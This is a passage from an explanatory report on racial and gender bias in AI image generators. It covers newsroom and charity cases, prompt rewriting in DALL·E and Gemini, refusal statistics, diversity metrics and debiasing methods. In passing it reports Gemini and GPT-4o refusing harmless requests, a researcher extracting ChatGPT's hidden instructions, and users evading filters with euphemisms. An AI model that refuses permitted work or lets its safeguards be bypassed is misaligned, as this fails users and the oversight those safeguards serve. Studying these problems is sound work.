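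Some charities have used generated pictures more carefully. In a project by Breast Cancer Now, women with incurable cancer imagined the future they would have with more time, and AI helped turn their ideas into photographs. Unlike people in a stock picture of a famine, these women had a say in what the pictures showed.

### Amnesty's pictures of Colombia

In spring 2023, Amnesty International's Norwegian branch posted three AI-generated images on Twitter to mark two years since protests in Colombia (Baker, *Amnesty International removes AI generated images after criticism*). One showed riot police holding a screaming girl with a Colombian flag. Amnesty wanted to illustrate police violence without exposing real protesters. It first defended the images but soon removed them, and it apologised, according to *Amnesty International Slammed Over AI Protest Images* (Pontone, 2023).

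Amnesty had attached a notice explaining how it made the images. Critics still feared that the images would confuse people and damage Amnesty's credibility, according to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo. In PetaPixel's *‘It Devalues Photographers’* (2023), Sam Gregory of the human rights network WITNESS warns that governments could use such cases to dismiss genuine footage of abuses as fake.

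The objections were more about trust than race. Amnesty had a good reason to hide protesters' faces, but it could have blurred real photographs or commissioned drawings, which few people would mistake for a record of the event.

### The food-benefit videos

During the American government shutdown in autumn 2025, AI-generated videos about SNAP, the federal food-assistance programme, spread on social media. KFF, a health policy organisation, found that they mostly showed Black women arguing with shop staff, stealing groceries or boasting about living on benefits. Some gained millions of views within days. White people are the largest racial group among SNAP recipients.

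Fox News Digital published an article under the headline "SNAP Beneficiaries Threaten to Ransack Stores Over Government Shutdown", according to TheWrap's *Fox News Digital Falls for AI Videos of Fake SNAP Beneficiaries’ Complaints*. It later changed the headline to say that AI videos of complaining recipients had gone viral. In an editor's note, Fox acknowledged that some of the videos "appear to have been generated by AI", WJBC (2025) reports. Techdirt criticises Fox for rewriting the article under the same URL and timestamp instead of issuing a proper correction.

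HuffPost's *This Racist SNAP Video Is Everywhere Online* found that one video linked in the Techdirt article showed a real woman, although Techdirt describes the footage as entirely AI-generated. An edited version shows her saying that taxpayers were responsible for her child but omits the context that she was joking.

The videos look deliberately racist, and some surely were, but without the prompts an outsider can't tell whether a maker asked for a Black woman or typed "a woman complaining about food stamps" and accepted whoever appeared. An audit could help by giving video generators that race-neutral prompt a few hundred times. If most of the women came out Black, the generators would be supplying part of the stereotype to people who only wanted clicks.

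### The altered arrest photograph

On 22 January 2026, the US attorney general announced the arrest of three people, including Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer in Minnesota. They faced federal charges over a protest that had disrupted a service at a St. Paul church where a local immigration official serves as a pastor. At 10:21 a.m. Eastern time, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted a photograph of Levy Armstrong with a neutral expression. The White House posted a version with tears on her face 33 minutes later, according to The Journal's *FACT FOCUS*, an Associated Press fact check. The badge of the person behind her and the lights beside her head were in the same positions in both pictures, so both came from the same photograph.

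The White House did not disclose the change, and its text called her a "far-left agitator". Fortune (2026) reports that her lawyer, who was present, says she was calm, and that she released her own video of the arrest the next day.

Someone had also darkened her skin, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. This may have been intentional, or a generator may have changed her skin colour while redrawing her face. To test whether generators do this, a researcher could give several of them the original photograph many times, ask only for tears, and measure whether the skin comes out darker.

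The tool the White House used is also uncertain. Khaleej Times' *White House X account alters protester photo to add tears* (2026) left open whether it was an AI tool. The New York Times then ran both pictures through detection software, which found signs of manipulation only in the White House version. EFF reports that the newspaper's reporters also made nearly identical pictures with Gemini and Grok. This shows that a generator could have made the White House version, but not which tool was used.

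When reporters asked about the picture, a White House spokesman replied that "the memes will continue". David Rand, a professor at Cornell University, thinks calling it a meme is an attempt to present it as a joke and avoid criticism (Huamani, 2026, *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue,’*). Zach Henry, a Republican consultant who generally praises the White House's social media team, says people who spend much of their time online will recognise a meme, but their grandparents may not, because it looks real.

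The picture could also matter in court. Jeffrey Lichtman, a defence lawyer, thinks some people may read her apparent fear as guilt, according to The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026). Another defence lawyer, Ron Kuby, expects no judge to dismiss the charges because of it. In November 2026, lawyers for the defendants in the church case argued that the charges were politically motivated, and prosecutors disagreed, according to Combs's *Cities Church Protest* (2026). There is no evidence so far that the picture has affected the case.

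### What crime news already does

In a study published in 2000, Travis Dixon and Daniel Linz compared television news in the Los Angeles area with official crime figures. Black people appeared as lawbreakers more often on television than in the figures, and white people less often. Dixon later repeated the comparison with newer broadcasts from the same area. The share of Black perpetrators now matched the crime figures, but white people were still over-represented as victims and police officers.

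The race of a suspect pictured in the news can influence viewers. In *Prime Suspects* (2000), Franklin Gilliam and Shanto Iyengar inserted a crime report into a local newscast. They showed some participants a Black suspect and others a white one, using the same face with altered skin colour. White viewers who saw the Black suspect held more negative attitudes about Black people and were more supportive of harsh crime policies. Black viewers did not react this way. In an earlier experiment by Mark Peffley and colleagues (1996), white viewers who already held negative stereotypes judged a Black murder suspect more likely to be guilty than a white one.

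Both experiments used photographs or television footage, so their results may not apply to an obvious drawing. They are more relevant to a realistic generated picture of "a suspect". If a newspaper illustrates a report of an unwitnessed burglary with a generated picture of the burglar, the picture suggests a race to readers even though the reporter doesn't know the burglar's race. SDXL drew mostly Black people for "criminal", so its picture would often show a Black burglar and repeat the stereotype.

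Readers can still imagine a stereotyped suspect when a news report leaves the suspect out. In Gilliam and Iyengar's study, about 60% of participants who saw a version of the crime report without a suspect remembered seeing one, and about 70% of those remembered him as Black. A picture of the broken window would at least not confirm what they imagined.

### What newsrooms allow

News organisations' rules mostly aim to prevent deception. The AP refuses to distribute AI-generated images it suspects of depicting reality falsely. It makes an exception when the image is itself the subject of a story and the caption labels it clearly, according to The Markup (2024). Reuters has long forbidden its photographers to add or remove elements of a picture, or to mislead viewers by changing its tones and colours. The altered arrest photograph would have broken both parts of that rule. The BBC's guidance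 requires human oversight and openness with the audience about AI. Wired said in 2023 that it would not replace stock photographs with AI-generated pictures, because many photographers depend on income from stock sales.

Newsrooms also differ in how they cover AI-generated images that become news themselves. When AI-generated images of Donald Trump circulated, the AP and the Los Angeles Times wrote about them without reprinting them. The Washington Post labelled one an "AI-GENERATED FAKE PHOTO", while the New York Post left the images unmarked and relied on the captions.

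A rule against deception does not necessarily prevent stereotypes. A cartoon of a dark-skinned burglar that is clearly labelled as AI-generated deceives nobody about its origin, but it still repeats a stereotype. Health Action International, a health charity, addresses content more directly. Under its image policy, which it updated for AI in 2025, pictures of people should be "equitable, accurate, and serve to counter stereotypes". These aims can conflict, since an accurate picture of a hospital ward may show a male surgeon and a female nurse, but an editor who follows them must at least consider who is in the picture.

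There is little evidence on whether newsrooms follow their own rules on generated images, but the evidence on text is discouraging. Russell and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, examined 100 newspaper articles that software had flagged as partly or wholly AI-written. Only five disclosed the use of AI. Some newspapers may not require disclosure, and the software can make mistakes, but such mistakes alone could hardly explain the other 95 cases. Without similar checks on images, there is little reason to assume that picture desks do much better.

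### Why a label is not enough

A label identifying a picture or video as AI-generated may not reach the people who see it. In one of the food-benefit videos, a woman in Atlanta supposedly told a reporter that she sold $2,000 of benefits a month for $1,200. The TikTok channel that posted it described all its content as AI-generated, according to Duke (2025), in *Fact Check*. That description may not appear with copies of the video on other sites. Similarly, the stock libraries tell buyers that a picture comes from AI, but a charity that uses the picture decides whether to tell donors.

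Hidden watermarks are meant to survive copying, but checks for them can give conflicting results. The Intercept used SynthID, Google's system for detecting marks that its AI tools leave in pictures, to check the arrest photograph that the White House had effectively admitted changing. The first check indicated that somebody had changed the photograph with Google's AI. A later check classified the same picture as authentic, and Google did not explain the discrepancy.

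Labels can have mixed effects even when viewers read them. Bünzli and Eppler (2026), in *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action*, ran three experiments with 2,580 people. Realistic generated pictures of disasters stirred emotions but did not increase support for climate action. They also reduced trust in the organisation behind the message, especially when people suspected AI or a label disclosed it. Hiding the origin did not avoid the problem, because people who suspected AI without being told became less willing to make personal sacrifices. A charity that uses realistic generated pictures of poverty might lose trust whether or not it labels them, though these experiments did not test charity appeals about poverty.

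People can lose trust in the sender of a generated picture and still believe the stereotype it shows. An "AI-generated" label corrects the claim that a particular woman shouted in a shop, but not the impression that women like her usually behave this way.

### The four questions for a picture desk

Readers are most likely to take a realistic picture as fact when a news outlet or a government publishes it. The altered arrest photograph was realistic and carried official authority, and it affected an identifiable person facing criminal charges. A generated picture of a hungry child affects no particular person, but it can shape how donors see millions of people. Police pictures such as those from Goodyear combine these risks when newspapers reprint them.

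Levy Armstrong had witnesses, a lawyer and her own video, and fact-checkers could compare the altered picture with the original within hours. A stereotyped stock picture has no original and never showed a real event, so an editor who recognises the cliché still could not prove the picture false. If one website removes the picture, it remains on every other site that bought it.

The outlet that publishes first tends to reach more people, but a corrected headline reaches only those who return to the article or hear about the mistake. The easiest safeguard for a picture desk is therefore to check who appears in a generated image before publishing it.

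## Adding diversity to the prompt: DALL·E 2 and Google Gemini

An image service can add a race or gender to the user's prompt to counter stereotypes without changing its image model. OpenAI introduced a similar fix in July 2022, which varied the people in pictures of jobs but left other stereotypes in place. In February 2024, Google's Gemini varied people even where this was historically inaccurate, and Google stopped it from drawing people at all. Services also refuse some requests, including legitimate ones. OpenAI published race and gender figures for the image model it released in March 2025, but not for its two main image releases of 2026.

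### How a prompt changes

If a user types "a portrait of a veterinarian", the service might instead send the image model "a portrait of a South Asian woman in her forties, a veterinarian in green scrubs". The next user who types the same words might get a Black man in his sixties. (Both examples are invented.) Each picture still shows one person, so the variety appears only across many requests.

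In January 2024, a developer asked DALL·E 3 for an image of a child named Kate cooking with friends. The rewritten prompt described the children as Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern, according to Popular AI's *ChatGPT image bias* (2026). The developer asked whether ethnicity could stay unspecified.

The method relies on the image model drawing the gender or race that the prompt names. Suppose that a model left to itself draws 90% men for some job, and that the rewriter changes 80% of the prompts, naming a man or a woman equally often. The share of men falls to

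$$0.8 \times 50\% + 0.2 \times 90\% = 58\%$$

If the rewriter changed every prompt, the share would be 50% no matter how skewed the model was. Rewriting also takes little work, because a provider can change the target by editing an instruction.

### OpenAI's change to DALL·E 2

On 18 July 2022, OpenAI announced a change to DALL·E 2 intended to make its images of people reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* says the change applied "at the system level" when a prompt described a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI did not say how the technique worked. That same month, a user on its developer forum complained that a character's ethnicity changed from one picture to the next, which would happen if the system chose an ethnicity at random for each picture.

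In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely after the change to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. At most one user in 12, or about 8%, could have said so before. OpenAI did not give the percentage before or after, so the share could have risen from 8% to 96%, or only from 1% to 12%, in which case most users still did not say the images were diverse. The question also did not cover whether people appeared in stereotyped roles.

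Bianchi and colleagues tested DALL·E after OpenAI had added these safeguards. Its pictures of occupations now showed a range of skin tones and both masculine and feminine faces. But when they asked for "an African man standing next to a house", the house was simpler and more worn-down than when they replaced "African" with "American". When they asked for "a disabled woman leading a meeting", the visibly disabled person seemed to be listening to someone else lead. This didn't happen when they replaced "disabled" with "blonde".

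These examples show where the method stops working, though not how often such pictures occur. Both prompts already specify who the person is, so a rule that fills in a missing race or gender has little to add. The stereotype is in the condition of the house or in who is speaking.

Users who rewrite prompts themselves run into similar limits. In Stable Diffusion, adding "from diverse cultures" produced more varied images of software developers and flight attendants. But many images for "a white terrorist" still showed the long beard that the model gave terrorists in general.

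### DALL·E 3 and the potato kings

OpenAI described its method more fully a year later, in the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). In an early trial, most pictures of people showed young white women. ChatGPT already turned users' requests into detailed prompts for DALL·E 3, so OpenAI adjusted ChatGPT's instructions to make it describe people more diversely.

OpenAI compared six set-ups, some of which had a second language model rewrite the prompt again. The scores measure how often each set-up did what the company wanted, and they are only meaningful relative to one another.

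| Second rewrite by | Untuned instructions | Tuned instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60.8 | 64.0 |
| GPT-4 | 71.6 | 75.3 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 71.1 | 77.1 |

OpenAI launched DALL·E 3 with the set-up that scored 64.0, an improvement of about 3 points out of a possible 16. It did not add a second rewrite because that would have made the service slower and more complex.

Some rewrites went wrong. One added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles to a prompt about tiny potato kings in a potato kingdom. Adding "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man in a park changed the park as well. In a concert scene, calling the guitarist "Asian" made the violinist look Asian too. The children Alenichev's prompts described as white may have come out Black for a similar reason, though in OpenAI's one example, calling the guitarist "African" had no such effect on the violinist.

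Automatically rewriting prompts can also hinder users who know exactly what they want. Popular AI cites an experiment in which 1,891 people tried to reproduce a target picture. DALL·E 3 did better than DALL·E 2, but automatic rewriting removed 58% of that advantage. This figure covers rewriting in general, not just the addition of race or gender.

In December 2023, the researcher Derek Leben got ChatGPT to reveal instructions to specify people's gender and ancestry, giving different ancestries "EQUAL probability". The rule was gone by the next month. It differed from OpenAI's 2022 target of reflecting the world's population, because some ancestries are far more common than others.

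### Gemini in February 2024

Google's Gemini app began generating pictures of people at the start of February 2024. Users who asked for German soldiers from 1943 got some pictures of Black soldiers in Nazi uniform. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) also mentions Black Vikings and an apparent refusal to draw white people. Google switched off the generation of people on 22 February, according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*.

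A day later, Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gave Google's explanation. Raghavan, a senior vice president, wrote that Google had wanted a request for football players to return a range of people, and a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" to return just that. He named two errors:

- Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range".
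- Over time, the model had become much more cautious than Google intended, and it refused some harmless prompts.

Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reported the complaint that Gemini often downplayed or ignored white people. Either error could explain this. A user who asked for a white couple might have received a mixed one because of the first error, or no image because of the second. Raghavan did not say whether the tuning rewrote prompts, changed the model or did both, so the episode is good evidence about forced variety but weaker evidence about prompt rewriting.

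Google later restored the feature. In August 2025, *Image editing in Gemini just got a major upgrade* (Sharon and Brichtova, 2025) announced a new editing model, which Google advertised with a picture of a blonde woman dressed as a bullfighter. In August 2026, Gemini's text answers drew the opposite complaint. *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (Euronews, 2026) reports that French users found Gemini's advice differed starkly depending on the nationality they named.

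### Why the rule needs context

A simple rule would add a random race whenever the prompt doesn't name one.

| Prompt | What the rule does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "A doctor" | Adds a race | More varied doctors |
| "A white veterinarian with a dog" | Nothing | What the user asked for |
| "A German soldier from 1943" | Adds a race | Misleading history |
| "Tiny potato kings" | Adds a race | People nobody asked for |

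The rule works for the first two prompts because it only has to look for words about race. The other two require knowledge of the Second World War and of potatoes. Some settings, such as ancient Rome, are harder still, because a crowd there should probably include some people from Africa, but not in equal numbers to every other group.

A language model has the necessary knowledge but must apply it every time. Suppose a service gets a million requests a day for pictures of people, and 2% of them have a historical setting. A rewriter that handles 95% of those correctly still gets 1,000 pictures a day wrong, and a user could embarrass the company with any one of them.

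OpenAI has tested for this problem with prompts for which it expected one particular result, such as "the founding fathers". *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports that DALL·E 3 matched the expectation 92% of the time, and GPT-4o image generation, the newer model built into ChatGPT, matched it 97% of the time. OpenAI does not say how many prompts it used.

### Two criticisms

The first criticism is that Gemini falsified history. Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation* reports that some critics blamed a "pro-diversity bias" in Google's culture, while others saw a well-meant but clumsy attempt at variety. Showing the Nazi army as racially mixed hides the racism on which the regime was built. A pupil might believe such a picture, though few adults would. The dispute also reached American politics, and an order against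 "woke AI" followed in 2025.

Bianchi and colleagues make the second criticism, that safeguards like DALL·E's hide some stereotypes and leave others in place. Rewriting prompts does not change the image model, so anyone who uses the model without the rewriter gets the old defaults. Adding a race to the prompt can also introduce a new stereotype. If a rewriter added "Middle Eastern" to "an accountant", for example, SDXL might produce the stereotypical bearded man.

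This criticism is strong for the worn-down house but weaker for jobs. People who look at a picture of an accountant don't see the model's defaults, and in the experiments by AlDahoul and colleagues, varied pictures changed viewers' estimates. A service that reliably drew varied accountants would spare its users one stereotype, even if the model still contained it.

Showing people the rewritten prompt would let them remove a wrong detail before publishing the picture, which would help with both problems. OpenAI's interface for developers already returns the rewritten prompt, according to Popular AI.

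### Refusing and blocking

A provider can also refuse to produce stereotyped images. The simplest method is to block prompts that contain forbidden words. Services also use software that checks the prompt and the finished picture, and the chatbot may decline the request.

If a provider blocks the word "terrorist", users can no longer get the bearded face by typing it. But a teacher also can't illustrate a lesson on the 2011 attacks in Norway, and anyone can still type "a man wearing a bomb". When OpenAI tested DALL·E 3, it found that people could get round filters this way, for example by writing "red liquid" for "blood". Blocking words doesn't help with a prompt like "a doctor", which contains nothing to block.

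OpenAI measured the downside of refusals for GPT-4o image generation by comparing its filters alone with the same filters plus refusals by the chatbot. "Unsafe" in this table means that the system produced something against OpenAI's rules.

| Test prompts | Unsafe, filters only | Unsafe, with chatbot refusals | Legitimate requests refused, filters only | Legitimate requests refused, with chatbot refusals |
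|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by human testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Those on violence, abuse or hate | 8.6% | 4.8% | 8.3% | 20.5% |
| Based on real-world use | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

With the testers' prompts, chatbot refusals prevented about a third of the unsafe results but more than doubled the refusals of legitimate requests. The system refused one in five legitimate requests about violence, abuse and hate. These prompts were meant to probe the system's limits, and the last row suggests that ordinary users are rarely refused wrongly. But history teachers and crime reporters make requests closer to those limits than most people do.

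OpenAI did not break these figures down by race or gender, although Datta and colleagues found that its refusals can differ between groups. A refusal can also insult the people it is meant to protect. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, written when GPT-4o image generation launched, OpenAI's head of model behaviour recalls that the system used to refuse requests such as "make this person's eyes look more Asian", which implied that the physical feature itself was offensive. OpenAI has since moved away from blanket refusals on sensitive subjects.

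OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that filtering the training data created or amplified demographic biases. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters on sexual and violent images, partly because the sexual images they removed included a disproportionate number of women.

### Measuring diversity

OpenAI uses two main measures of diversity. It generates 20 pictures for each prompt and first checks whether more than one gender or race appears. It then calculates Shannon entropy, which shows how evenly the pictures are divided between groups. Scaled to run from 0 to 1, the formula is

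$$H = -\frac{1}{\log_2 k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $k$ is the number of groups and $p_i$ is the share of group $i$. A group with no pictures adds nothing to the sum. For gender, 20 pictures might give these results:

| Men | Women | More than one gender? | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | No | 0 |
| 19 | 1 | Yes | 0.29 |
| 15 | 5 | Yes | 0.81 |
| 10 | 10 | Yes | 1 |

One woman among 20 people is enough to satisfy the first measure. Entropy is stricter, but it doesn't show which group dominates, so 19 women and one man would score 0.29, the same as 19 men and one woman.

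These are some of OpenAI's results for prompts that describe one person, such as "a happy person" or "a doctor":

| | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| White people | 90% | 67% |
| Black people | 0% | 19% |
| East Asian people | 7% | 2% |
| Prompts that gave both genders | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts that gave more than one race | 52% | 85% |
| Average entropy, gender | 0.17 | 0.27 |
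| Average entropy, race | 0.13 | 0.36 |

The newer model did better on every diversity measure, but for 54% of the prompts all 20 pictures still showed the same gender. The overall share of men doesn't show this. A set with 79% men would have an entropy of 0.74, but the average across prompts was 0.27, so most prompts gave nearly all men or nearly all women. The racial mix was also far from the world's population. Only 2% of the people were Indian, and the East Asian share fell.

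For group prompts, such as three construction workers, the newer model produced 56% men, and each prompt produced both genders at least once. This is partly because a picture of three people has three chances to include a woman.

OpenAI's figures for DALL·E 3 are far more skewed than those of Klassert and colleagues. The addendum gives only a few sample prompts, so outsiders cannot repeat the test to find out why.

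### What providers publish now

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), which covers GPT Image 2, and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) concentrate on deliberate misuse. In the test of ChatGPT Images 2.5, for example, 0.36% of the prompts designed to produce hateful pictures got one past the safeguards. Neither card gives figures on the race or gender of the people drawn, or on how often requests were wrongly refused.

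Google has published even less on this subject. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) says that specialised teams evaluated "representation" but gives no results, and Mucher and colleagues later found that a version of this model drew very few Black people. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) also give no results on representation, though both recommend the models for "historically accurate scenes". Google has since released a newer image model, Nano Banana 2.1, listed in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* with a date of October 2026.

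OpenAI said in 2025 that it planned to put more diverse examples into the later stages of training. It also hopes eventually to adapt the people in an image to the user's location when the prompt doesn't specify what they look like. A user in Nairobi who asked for a doctor would then usually get a Black one, which would probably suit that user better than a worldwide average, but a user in Warsaw would hardly ever see a Black doctor.

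## Retraining and steering the model itself

Developers can also correct the image model itself, or steer it while it turns noise into a picture. In tests on downloadable models, the best methods made the numbers of men and women in pictures of jobs nearly equal, and some also evened out the racial mix. Correcting how people are shown is harder. In November 2026, researchers reported that generators tend to draw men doing a job and women posing for the camera, even when the prompt specifies the gender. An even mix of people may also be the wrong target for a word such as "terrorist".

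### Twelve versions of SDXL

AlDahoul and colleagues corrected SDXL by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of pictures. They built the corrected model, SDXL-Inc, in four steps:

1. For each pairing of six races and two genders, they used SDXL to generate pictures of people in 21 professions. These prompts named the race, the gender and the job.
2. They gave the pictures new captions that named only the job.
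3. They fine-tuned SDXL separately on each of the 12 sets of pictures, which produced 12 sets of weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. With one set, SDXL draws an Indian woman when asked for a doctor. With another, it draws a Black man.
4. For each new image, the program picks one of the 12 sets at random.

A developer can change the odds in the last step to get a different mix. AlDahoul and colleagues used equal odds, so each race should make up 16.7% of the people and each gender half. They also tested the GPT-4 prompt rewriting described earlier, which leaves SDXL unchanged.

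| Share of images | SDXL | SDXL-Inc | SDXL with GPT-4 rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security guards who are Black | 87.5% | 19.8% | 17.8% |
| Accountants who are White | 80.5% | 17.4% | 17.1% |
| Doctors who are Latinx | 3.1% | 5.7% | 9.1% |
| Doctors who are women | 4.9% | 50.4% | 50.0% |
| Nurses who are women | 99.3% | 52.2% | 49.8% |

Across eight professions and eight descriptions such as "intelligent", the standard deviation of the gender shares fell from 40.3 to 2.7, roughly the difference between a typical split of 90 to 10 and one of 53 to 47. None of the eight descriptions was in the fine-tuning data. They included "criminal" and "terrorist", for which SDXL-Inc also drew the races much more evenly. Each set of weights had probably learned to draw one kind of person, however the prompt described that person.

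The low share of Latinx doctors may be partly a labelling error, because the classifier often fails to recognise Latinx faces from SDXL.

By these counts, retraining worked no better than rewriting. Its advantage is that it doesn't need a language model to process every prompt, but this also means that nothing checks the context. As AlDahoul and colleagues describe it, the program picks a set of weights regardless of the prompt, so a request for a German soldier from 1943 could go wrong as it did in Gemini.

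SDXL-Inc also learned from SDXL's own pictures, so its Middle Eastern men may still look alike. To address this, the team built a second model, SDXL-Div, by fine-tuning SDXL on about 16,000 real photographs from the website Flickr, sorted by race with their classifier. The average similarity between Middle Eastern faces fell from 0.61 to 0.41, and between Latinx faces from 0.54 to 0.39.

Labelling errors may explain part of this improvement. The classifier has trouble recognising Middle Eastern people in real photographs, so some of the 1,551 photographs it labelled Middle Eastern may show people from other groups, which would have made the new faces more varied. But SDXL-Div also drew Middle Eastern men with different amounts of facial hair, which SDXL rarely did.

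### Training towards a chosen mix

AlDahoul and colleagues needed a separate set of weights for each group. Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, had already trained a single model to produce a chosen mix. During training, their program generates a batch of images and a classifier estimates the gender and race of each face. The program then works out the smallest set of changes that would give the batch the desired mix, and assigns each image a target group. It adjusts the model to reduce a total error, or loss:

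$$L = L_{\text{align}} + \lambda_{\text{img}} L_{\text{img}} + \lambda_{\text{face}} L_{\text{face}}$$

$L_{\text{align}}$ is high when the classifier places faces outside their target groups. $L_{\text{img}}$ is high when the picture differs too much from the one the original model would have made, and $L_{\text{face}}$ is high when the face stops looking real. The two $\lambda$ values set how much $L_{\text{img}}$ and $L_{\text{face}}$ count.

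Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 1,000 occupations and tested it on 50 others. The average gap between the shares of men and women fell from 67 to 16 percentage points, roughly equivalent to going from an 84–16 split to a 58–42 split. The average gap between racial groups fell from 42 to 9 points.

However, there were only four racial groups, and one combined White, Middle Eastern and Latino people, so a model could draw no Middle Eastern people and still get a perfect score.

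Correcting bias in one trait sometimes worsened it in another. When the team corrected only race, the gender gap grew from 67 to 74 points. When they corrected both race and gender, the share of people aged about 40 or over fell from 20% to 15%. They then added a target of 25% for that age group and got 24.8%.

The method also depends on the classifier. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the network that estimates the noise, the model sometimes learned to draw people whom the classifier labelled as one gender but human viewers saw as the other. They recommend fine-tuning the text encoder instead, which reduced this problem.

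In 2023, Rohit Gandikota and colleagues proposed a faster method called Unified Concept Editing. It calculates new values for the weights that connect words to the picture, without a long training run. In a comparison by Shen and colleagues, it reduced the gender gap only from 67 to 59 points, but it changed the rest of the picture less than Shen's method did. Gandikota's team might have got better results with its own settings.

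### Steering while the picture forms

Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the calculation at each step of noise removal. Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Diffusion*, added a fairness term, $\gamma$, to the usual guidance formula. In simplified form, the noise estimate becomes

$$\tilde{\epsilon}_{\text{fair}} = \tilde{\epsilon} + \gamma, \qquad \gamma = \pm\, s_e \big[\epsilon(e_1) - \epsilon(e_2)\big]$$

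Here $\tilde{\epsilon}$ is the usual estimate with guidance, $\epsilon(e_1)$ and $\epsilon(e_2)$ are the network's estimates for the phrases "female person" and "male person", and $s_e$ sets how strongly the correction acts. For each image, the program randomly chooses plus, which pushes the picture towards a woman, or minus, which pushes it towards a man. A developer who wants 70% women can have the program choose plus 70% of the time.

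Friedrich and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 150 occupations. The median share of women moved to within four percentage points of 50%, both for jobs where the model had generated mostly men and for jobs where it had generated mostly women. Some individual jobs stayed further from 50%. "Dishwasher" was especially difficult because the word also means a machine.

Fair Diffusion can use a list of words to decide when to apply the correction. Shen and colleagues object that this does not help with occupations missing from the list.

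ITI-GEN, another method from 2023, adds learned tokens to the prompt. A token is a word or part of a word, which the text encoder turns into numbers. ITI-GEN uses reference photographs to learn numbers that stand for each group, such as women or Black people. It then adds every combination of these tokens to the prompt and makes the same number of pictures with each.

AlDahoul and colleagues trained their own version of ITI-GEN on 50 photographs per gender and 25 per race, then compared it with SDXL-Inc on unusual prompts, such as one for an animal trainer with a pet tiger. ITI-GEN produced the intended race in 50.4% of the images and SDXL-Inc in 76%. The comparison may be unfair to ITI-GEN, because its developers warn against prompts that differ much from the one used in training.

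The easiest way to steer a model is to lower its guidance, though this usually makes individual images worse. In *MineTheGap*, Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues (2025) generated images from 45 prompts with three versions of Stable Diffusion and found that bias increased with guidance. Their score compares the images with many written interpretations of the prompt, so it also detects oddities that a count of race and gender would miss, such as an older model's tendency to draw nurses in black and white.

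### Results on newer models

Most early methods were designed for older versions of Stable Diffusion, in which the text influences the picture through separate connections. In Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev, the text and the picture pass through the same layers and influence each other. In *FairFlow*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that as Stable Diffusion 3 forms a picture from a neutral prompt, its internal version of the text drifts towards the stereotype. They concluded that correcting the text alone is not enough.

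FairFlow adds a learned correction, during the early part of generation, to the layers where the stereotype enters. To find these layers, the researchers generated pairs of pictures from the same noise, with prompts that differed only in gender or race, and copied the output of a single layer from the first run into the second. They considered the layer important if this made the second picture look much more like the first. Four layers stood out in FLUX.1-dev and six in Stable Diffusion 3.

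Chen and colleagues compared FairFlow with four other methods on 100 occupations. Their fairness score is 1 if all groups appear equally often and 0 if only one group appears. The table shows the average of the scores for gender, race and the two combined. Software rated image quality from 0 to 1.

| Method | Fairness, FLUX.1-dev | Fairness, Stable Diffusion 3 | Image quality, Stable Diffusion 3 | Extra seconds, Stable Diffusion 3 |
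|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.75 | – |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 6.0 |
| Weak Guidance | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| FairImagen | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 3.2 |
| BiasNeuron | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.74 | – |
| FairFlow | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.06 |

With two groups, the score is twice the share of the rarer one. FairFlow raised FLUX.1-dev's gender score from 0.08 to 0.60, equivalent to raising the rarer gender's share from 4% to 30%. The result may be closer to an even split than it looks, because the team made only six images per prompt. If they averaged the score over prompts, choosing the gender in each image by coin toss would give a score of only about 0.69.

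Fair Diffusion balanced gender slightly better than FairFlow on Stable Diffusion 3, but it greatly reduced image quality, and its pictures matched the prompts less well. FairFlow performed worse on that model when it corrected gender and race together. Image quality fell to 0.67, and a stronger correction made both quality and fairness worse.

All of these fairness scores come from DeepFace, which often mistakes generated women for men, especially when the women look unhappy. A method could therefore raise its score by making more of the women smile, without drawing more women.

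Adjusting the numbers that represent the prompt can still help on newer models. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) describes a way to do this without training. In a test on FLUX with 100 images per profession, the method made gender and race more varied for jobs such as carpenter and judge, and the images still fitted the job about as well as before.

The methods are hard to rank overall because each team chooses its own test. Smith and colleagues found no standard benchmark for these corrections, and the code for some important methods is unavailable. They propose that a benchmark should measure image quality, faithfulness to the prompt, side effects and performance on new subjects, as well as bias.

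### Women who pose

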